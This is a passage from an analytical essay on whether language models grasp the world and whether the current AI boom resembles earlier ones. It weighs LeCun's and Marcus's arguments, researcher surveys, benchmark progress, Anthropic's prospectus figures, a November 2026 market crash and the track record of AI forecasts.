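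In 2025 some of the same researchers, led by Keyon Vafa, came close to testing the comparison with gravity. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, and it did this well. But when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. A model can therefore make good predictions using a patchwork of rules that fails on a new task.

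The type of training data also matters. Li and colleagues trained another Othello network on about 112,000 championship games, and 5% of its top predictions were illegal. This network had far fewer games to learn from, and experts avoid most of the moves that the rules allow. Written language resembles those championship games more than the random ones, because people write about what interests them and leave out what everyone knows.

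Othello is also much simpler than the world, which helps the network because the moves completely determine the board. A text doesn't determine the facts, since writers lie, make mistakes and invent stories. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to natural language. Looking inside language models has produced less clear results, as in the study that compared them with brain scans.

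### The object on the table

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a prediction that is easier to check than the octopus story. He said that a model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, because he believed no text explains something so obvious.

GPT-4 answered such questions correctly a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has used the remark as an example of how badly sceptics predict progress. GPT-4 also accepts pictures, so it wasn't a perfect test of learning from text alone. But by 2019, models trained only on text had solved most of the sentences about trophies and suitcases, which require similar knowledge.

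LeCun made the same mistake that Bar-Hillel made with his toy box example. Text can convey that objects on a table move with it even if nobody states this directly, because people write about coffee that spilled when someone bumped the table and about waiters who cross a room with glasses on a tray.

One correct answer is still weak evidence of a general grasp of physics. Transcripts of the interview are online, so newer models may have trained on the example. A minimal pair would be a better test. In both versions somebody pushes a table a metre to the left, but in one a cup stands on the table and in the other a lamp hangs above the table. A model that has only learned "things move with tables" will get the lamp wrong. The paired errands that included the car wash come closest to such a test. The best model matched the human raters, so the knowledge is evidently learnable, but the weakest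 did badly.

Commentators disagree. Catherine Thorbecke, a newspaper columnist, writes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that language models turned out "far more grounded than critics expected". In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, written more than three years after GPT-2, Marcus still blamed the models' mistakes on their lack of a world model. He also complained that LeCun, who used to attack him for this view, had adopted it without crediting him. LeCun has kept to his broader position. At a trade fair in Las Vegas, he said there was "absolutely no way" that current types of language model would reach human intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*.

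### LeCun's case for world models

By a world model, LeCun means a program that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here, s is the state, a is the action and t is the time. A system plans by using f to predict where several series of actions would lead, scoring the results and picking the best. In the 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gives the example of driving beside a cliff. A driver with a world model knows in advance that turning the wheel towards the edge would be fatal. A system that learns only by trial and error would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn this. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, but they wrote f by hand. LeCun wants machines to learn it, mainly by watching video.

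In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun compares the data a child takes in through sight with the text used to train a language model. The optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A large collection of training text is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much, though it would take a person 170,000 years to read. He infers that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

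Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, however, because an hour of looking at a wall counts for as much as an hour of watching someone cook. Children who are blind from birth also learn that an object on a table moves when the table does. Thorbecke notes that people often cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that language is enough. But Keller had a sense of touch, and she understood her first word, "water", when her teacher spelled it into one hand while water ran over the other. Her case suggests that a learner can do without sight, but it isn't evidence that language is enough without any contact with the world.

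Learning from video has also proved harder than learning from text. A language model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words, but nobody can list all the possible next seconds of a film. LeCun proposes having the network predict a summary of what comes next, without details such as the exact position of every leaf. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested this idea with a method from research on infants. They showed a network possible and impossible events, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and measured how far each event departed from its prediction. The network's errors were usually larger for the impossible event, while language models that accept video scored close to chance.

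According to The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right*, 128 hours of video were enough for the network to learn the basics. That is impressive, but the comparison with language models wasn't quite equal, because the experimenters read the network's errors directly, while the language models had to answer in words. The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, so the result is little evidence about the systems of autumn 2026.

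Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on the impossible events even though it had trained on images, so adding pictures doesn't guarantee that a model understands physics. This complicates a common reply to the octopus argument, which is that leading systems no longer learn from text alone. Developers now train them on images and sound too, often with captions that connect the words to what they describe. Bender and Koller deliberately left out that connection in another example, in which a model gets English text and unrelated photographs and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They accepted in 2020 that data with such a connection could teach a model meaning, to the extent that the data captures what speakers intend.

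In 2026 LeCun made his case in terms of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as saying that language models do well in areas where reasoning consists of manipulating symbols, but will "never" manage everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. LeCun can't see how anyone could build a reliable agent that doesn't predict the consequences of its actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models, so he has a financial interest in being right.

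His premise about agents is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out language models. A reasoning model that writes "if I delete this file, the program won't start" has predicted a consequence in words. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate such predictions are for different tasks. They will probably work better for deleting files than for carrying a full tray through a crowded room.

### Lacking understanding and failing at a task

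The claim that language models don't understand is different from the claim that they will fail at a particular task, and only the second can be tested by performance. In 2020, Bender and Koller considered systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They wrote that if such systems became as accurate as others, this would seem to contradict their argument. But they then suggested that the lesson might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. On that view, even a perfect translation would be no evidence that the system understood the text, though the translation would be just as useful.

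Their prediction that the octopus will fail a "sufficiently sensitive test" has a similar weakness. If a model passes, a critic can always reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough. The dispute can continue whatever the models do, which may be why NLP researchers were about evenly split in 2022 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. Carchidi complains in *What Language Models Don't Do For Us* that people have mostly used the models to support views they already held.

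Whether models understand may matter for other reasons, for example to someone studying how children learn to speak. The question can also suggest where to look for failures. A model that has learned about the world only from text should perform worst in situations that people seldom describe, and researchers can check that. But a forecast of what models will be able to do has to specify a task, a standard and preferably a date. LeCun named a task in his remark about the table, and he was wrong. His claim about agents could be made as definite by predicting, for instance, that no system built mainly on a language model will be able to clear and clean an unfamiliar kitchen by 2030. If that prediction proved correct, it would count heavily against the human-level version of the claim, since a great many jobs involve handling objects. It would hardly affect the wide-use version, because a firm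 that uses a program to answer letters needs it only to produce text.

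## How the present boom compares with earlier ones

Sceptics cite history as much as the remaining obstacles. They argue that this boom will end badly because earlier ones did. The strength of that argument depends on how similar the booms are and on what people actually promised.

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares the boom in language models with the expert systems boom of the 1980s. Muehlhauser (2016) traced well-known forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know how far to trust predictions about AI. The table combines their findings with the histories of machine translation and SHRDLU.

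| | Machine translation, 1954–66 | Early AI, 1956–73 | Expert systems, 1980–87 | Language models, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers showed | Some sixty prepared Russian sentences | Programs that played games, solved puzzles or moved toy blocks | Programs that configured computers or suggested diagnoses | Chatbots that answer, translate, write and program |
| How general it was | One pair of languages, 250 words | A separate program for each small problem | A separate set of rules for each field | One model for many tasks and languages |
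| Who paid | US agencies, about $20 million | Mostly governments | Governments and companies (about $1 billion in 1985) | Companies, investors and lenders ($252 billion in 2024) |
| Who used it | A few government offices | Researchers | Many large companies, for narrow jobs | Hundreds of millions of people and most large US companies |
| What ended it | A report on cost and quality | Slow progress and government cuts | Costly upkeep, cheaper ordinary computers, military cuts | Still going, though shares fell sharply in November 2026 |

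Adjusted for inflation, the $252 billion is about 85 times the 1985 figure. The comparison is rough because the $252 billion covers every kind of AI and includes company takeovers, but the gap is too large for any change of definition to close.

The early booms depended on a few officials. ALPAC's seven members could stop most American funding for translation research with one report, and Lighthill's report did something similar in Britain. No committee could do that now, but private investors can all lose confidence in the same month, and government departments rarely do so that quickly.

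### Expert systems had customers too

People were already paying for AI products in the 1980s, though supporters of the present boom often cite paying customers as a difference this time. Muehlhauser quotes a standard history of the field, which says that by 1986 a program that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

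Senator explains why these savings didn't produce a lasting industry. Expert systems couldn't learn, so somebody had to keep rewriting the rules as the world changed. Several firms sold "shells", programs that could reason from rules but came without any. The shells sold badly because customers still had to write the rules, which was the expensive part. Many systems also automated too little of a job. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work, so even a program that diagnosed well saved the doctor little time.

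Language models largely avoid the problem of the empty shell because they already contain knowledge of most subjects. They still have the last problem, which is that automating a task changes little if the task is a small part of the work. For example, a program that drafts a firm's letters perfectly will have little effect if the clerks spend most of the day on the telephone.

Rule processing survived the AI winter that began in 1987, which destroyed companies and careers. Oracle and other companies built it into their databases, where people kept using it without calling it AI. That winter is therefore poor evidence that a useful technology falls out of use when its boom ends.

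### What the pioneers promised

According to Muehlhauser, over-optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would overtake human intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

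Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Sceptical articles still repeat Minsky's promise of a machine with average human intelligence within eight years, which comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied saying it, and colleagues accused the reporter of inventing other quotations. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services.

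Not all researchers shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, expected it to take more than 50 years and has been right so far.

After about 1973, researchers mostly stopped making such promises. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was about selling narrow expert systems. One search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. The search was far from complete, and about 70% of the 65 forecasts it found in all came from three small groups. Even the date of the first winter is uncertain. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

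This history weakens the idea that AI follows a regular cycle in which researchers promise human-level AI, fail and lose their funding. Only one earlier boom clearly fits that pattern. The present boom is the second in which leading figures have said that human-level AI is near, and one earlier case isn't enough to predict how this one will end. The earlier case does show that brilliant people who knew the technology well could be wrong by decades.

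### Hanson's case for slow and steady change

*This Time Isn't Different*, by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that most earlier AI booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data. Hanson was replying to the columnist David Brooks, who had written that AI would now succeed because of these three things. Hanson had joined the 1980s boom himself, leaving a doctorate in physics to work on AI at Lockheed.

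Hanson is clearly right about hardware. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Minsky and Schank said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that had become practical as computers got cheaper. He is less convincing about data, because expert systems ran on rules that people wrote by hand. Still, if the three factors were present when earlier booms failed, they can't guarantee success by themselves. That is enough to refute Brooks, but it doesn't show that this boom will fail. Computers were getting cheaper in 1984 and still are, but people can now train a language model that nobody could have trained then.

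Hanson's more interesting argument is about jobs. Suppose the capability a machine needs to take over a job ranges over 20 factors of ten, with jobs spread evenly across them. If machines become ten times as capable every five years, they can take over another twentieth of the jobs in that time, or about 1% a year. Machines improve exponentially, but people lose jobs at a slow and steady rate, as Hanson says they have for centuries.

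This conclusion depends on jobs being spread evenly. If 40% of jobs sat within a single factor of ten, say because they mainly require competent reading and writing, machines could take over very few of them for decades and then most of them within five years. A general method makes this clustering more likely, because one improvement helps with many tasks at once. Nobody has measured the spread, so Hanson's picture remains a plausible guess.

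In his essay, which dates from about 2014, before the transformer existed, he denies that machines will soon do nearly all jobs. He is therefore arguing against the human-level version of the claim, and he doesn't deny that AI will be useful. In a parable he wrote around 1986, a king wastes a fortune on badly run searches for gold and finally cuts off the money, even though there is gold in the hills.

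### Marcus and the wall

In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in March 2022, Gary Marcus argued that training larger networks on more data would not produce general intelligence, and that developers should combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. GPT-4 came out a year later. In 2024, Marcus went through the essay point by point in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

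He assesses 21 points and marks none wrong, rating most "still true" and the rest pending or open. Some are predictions that could have failed, such as his doubt about the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists. Many others are too vague to be easily proved wrong, such as "Current deep-learning systems frequently succumb to stupid errors", which doesn't specify how many errors count as frequent. He also wrote that self-driving cars had seen no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

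Marcus concedes "obvious and immense progress" but says the essay was about general intelligence, and that he would now soften its title. That defence is fair to the essay's text, but it also means the essay gave readers little help in foreseeing the next two years.

Marcus's technical reason for scepticism goes back to a 1998 experiment, which he describes in Hoffmann's 2025 interview, *Not on the Best Path*. He trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers in binary. They could repeat new even numbers but failed on odd ones. In binary, even numbers end in 0 (six is 110) and odd numbers end in 1 (seven is 111), so a network trained only on even numbers has learned nothing that would make it write a final 1. Marcus concludes that neural networks handle cases between their training examples but fail on cases beyond them.

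He says the October 2024 paper by Apple researchers, which included the problem about Oliver's kiwis, shows the same thing. The paper only partly supports him, because the strongest models still did well when the names and numbers were changed. Far fewer cases also fall outside the training data of a model trained on a large share of everything people have written, so a weakness that made the 1998 networks fail may rarely affect users.

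In the same interview Marcus said that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns and that large training runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them. The available measurements don't show a slowdown. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score on this index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index depends on the quality of its benchmarks, and no point on its scale marks human ability, but the best score should have levelled off if progress had stalled.

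Marcus can answer that much of the progress since 2024 came from training models to reason, not just from scaling them up, and he may be right that scaling alone was not enough. Whether this weakens the general-method version of the claim depends on whether that training counts as part of the same method. Reasoning models are still transformers trained on text, and the additional training improved translation as well as mathematics. But if progress depends on finding another such addition every few years, we can't simply extend the trend.

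### What researchers told surveys

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that such AI "could come as early as 2026", and noted that forecasts like his help justify enormous spending.

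The survey had 475 participants, mostly academics, according to The Decoder. Participants chose which parts to answer, and often only a small share answered a given part. For example, only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body (AAAI, 2025). If a third of participants answered the question on scaling, the 76% would represent about 120 people. That question also used the phrase "current approaches" when reasoning models were only just appearing, so respondents may have disagreed about whether to include them.

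A chapter of the same report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, deals with hype. Its chair, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI. The chapter states that all hype bubbles burst, since hype goes beyond reality. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether present expectations are hype. Of the 36% of participants who answered this part, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality. The chapter interprets this to mean that people overrate AI. Most of those who disagreed probably meant that, but the question didn't distinguish overrating from underrating.

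Both the chapter and Senator use the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse and then recover to a realistic level. The chapter cites Gartner's estimate that generative AI had just passed its peak in November 2024. Senator, writing later, describes it as just approaching the peak. If experts can't agree on whether the peak has passed, the cycle is not much use for predicting when a boom will end.

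NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 by Michael and colleagues had mixed views on scaling. Only 17% trusted it, but 57% saw recent large models as significant progress towards AGI. The survey also found that 72% thought the field focused too much on scale, which is compatible with seeing the models as progress. Although 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, most of them chose "weakly agree", and only 7% of all respondents agreed outright.

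In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense; they had guessed that 49% would. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other contact with the world. For text-only models, it was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Because the survey let respondents define "understand" for themselves, this gap may reflect different meanings of the word as much as different views of the technology.

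### How long language tests last

The strongest evidence that this boom is different is still the range of tasks that one model can do without a new program or new rules for each. The speed at which models master new language tests is a second, less reliable sign. Models took about eight years to master the Winograd schemas. They took about a year to pass the estimate of human performance on GLUE, a collection of language tests from 2018, and less than two years to do the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Researchers then wrote far harder questions. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions from many academic fields, came out in January 2025, the leading models got less than 10% right. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November.

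A test may also have a short life because it was easy or because systems were trained specifically for it, and GLUE attracted far more effort than the Winograd schemas did in their early years. The sequence does rule out the pattern of the 1970s, when programs succeeded on a demonstration and then made no headway on the next, larger problem. Each time researchers wrote a harder test, the same kind of system made progress on it.

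### Revenue and profit

In October 2025 OpenAI said 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Most of them paid nothing, so revenue is a better measure of how much the technology is worth to its users. Until recently the public had to rely on run rates, which companies calculate by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve. No auditor has to check a run rate, and the calculation assumes the month was typical.

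Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, provides proper accounts for one of the leading developers. The following figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*:

| Period | Revenue ($ million) | Operating loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 551 |
| 2024 | 386 | 2,980 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 8,060 |
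| First half of 2026 | 16,286 | 693 |

Auditors normally check the annual figures in a prospectus but not the part-year figures, so the last row is less certain than the others. News reports such as *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also gave a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. About $72.4 billion of that loss came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares, not from spending. Anthropic had raised funds partly through these notes, which became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss to the company.

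Anthropic's customers include large American companies as well as other start-ups. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months. However, five customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the company warned that large customers could cut their spending.

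Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable but notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter and that it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. That is about 25 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. The commitments make sense only if sales keep growing very quickly, so a developer with a popular product could still go bankrupt.

It is less clear whether customers profit. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, even though more large firms were using AI agents widely. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI fail. The technology may still be useful, since a firm may save time without being able to measure it, or pass the savings on to its customers when competitors use the same tools. But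 firms won't keep increasing their spending forever if, unlike DuPont, they can't put a number on their savings.

### The crash of November 2026

AI shares began to fall steeply in the autumn. At the start of November, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked one fall to the American midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. Later that month the Nasdaq, an exchange dominated by technology companies, had its worst week since 2020. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reported that its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value.

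Croucher thinks the crash reflected investors' doubts about how companies pay for AI, and the details mostly support him. Interest rates were high and rising, Anthropic's recent listing was a test of what investors would pay, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was in a leadership crisis. No failed demonstration or disappointing model set off the fall. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year before. The big cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but the European Central Bank found that for most of them, spending now exceeded the cash coming in. They borrow much of the difference.

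Marcus had said in the 2025 interview that the market might crash, and he expected hallucinations to limit what companies could earn. Such doubts may explain part of the crash, since lenders want to know whether AI will earn enough to repay them. But Anthropic's sales grew about fourteenfold in a year while its models still hallucinated.

Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* cites a *Wall Street Journal* comparison with the collapse of internet shares in 2000. Nvidia had lost 48% from its peak, while Intel lost 60% in 2000. Many internet companies disappeared after the collapse and investors lost fortunes, but internet use kept growing every year. Senator gives the internet as his example of a boom that was justified in the end. He says a boom can end in disillusionment, as with expert systems, in a slow return to realism, or in success on the scale that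 its supporters promised. Internet shares crashed and the internet succeeded within a few years of each other, so the same boom can have more than one of these endings.

A financial bust could nevertheless slow the technology. Fakti cites forecasts of up to $7 trillion of spending on infrastructure by 2030 and at most $3.6 trillion of revenue from it. If lenders refuse to cover the difference, developers will have fewer chips to train new models, and methods that improve with computing power will improve more slowly. The delay would hurt the human-level version of the claim most, because that version sets a date. The wide-use version is safer, because a trained model is a file that people can keep running after its maker goes bankrupt, and running it costs much less than training its successor.

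### Forecasts since 2016

When researchers have written down numbers in advance, they have usually underestimated language models. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, collected the evidence in 2023. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had arranged a contest in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, estimated scores for June 2022. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and MATH contains problems from school competitions:

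| Test | Best score in 2021 (%) | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44 | 57 | 68 |
| MATH | 7 | 13 | 50 |

The forecasters had thought a score of even 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even less progress. He then adjusted his expectations, and his forecasts for 2023 were close to the results.

In a broader survey in 2016, machine learning researchers also underestimated progress in language and programming, but they overestimated it in robotics and games. Those surveyed in mid-2022 still thought a program that could write a high school history essay was years away, but ChatGPT could do it within months. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its expert panel's forecasts with results and concluded in 2026 that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. The panel expects AGI, under a demanding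 definition, around 2050 if it comes this century. The experts may be too cautious about that date too, but their benchmark forecasts don't prove it, because high scores may not lead to machines that can do whole jobs.

Some enthusiasts have made more accurate forecasts. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits he was wrong in 2015 to dismiss people who took advanced AI seriously. He reports that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions for 2025, and that their main error was to underestimate how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the total was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews chose these examples himself, and he works for the funder, since renamed, that commissioned Muehlhauser's study. The investment forecast also tests how much other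 people believe in AI rather than what AI can do.

Enthusiasts have a much worse record of predicting when AI will replace people. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and *AI Perception vs. Reality* notes that social scientists planned for truck drivers to lose their jobs to self-driving trucks that didn't arrive on time. Amodei's "as early as 2026" committed him to very little, but the year is almost over and there is no agreement that human-level AI has arrived. These misses were about whole occupations, often ones involving physical work or legal responsibility, while the successful forecasts were mostly about test scores and money over a year or two.

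The NLP researchers who expected a winter by 2032 may yet be right. Their definition requires funding and job opportunities to fall by at least half from their peak, regardless of share prices. Funding rose enormously in the four years after the survey, which makes a winter easier to reach because the fall would be measured from a higher peak. A field that grew tenfold and then shrank by 60% would meet the definition and still be four times its original size.
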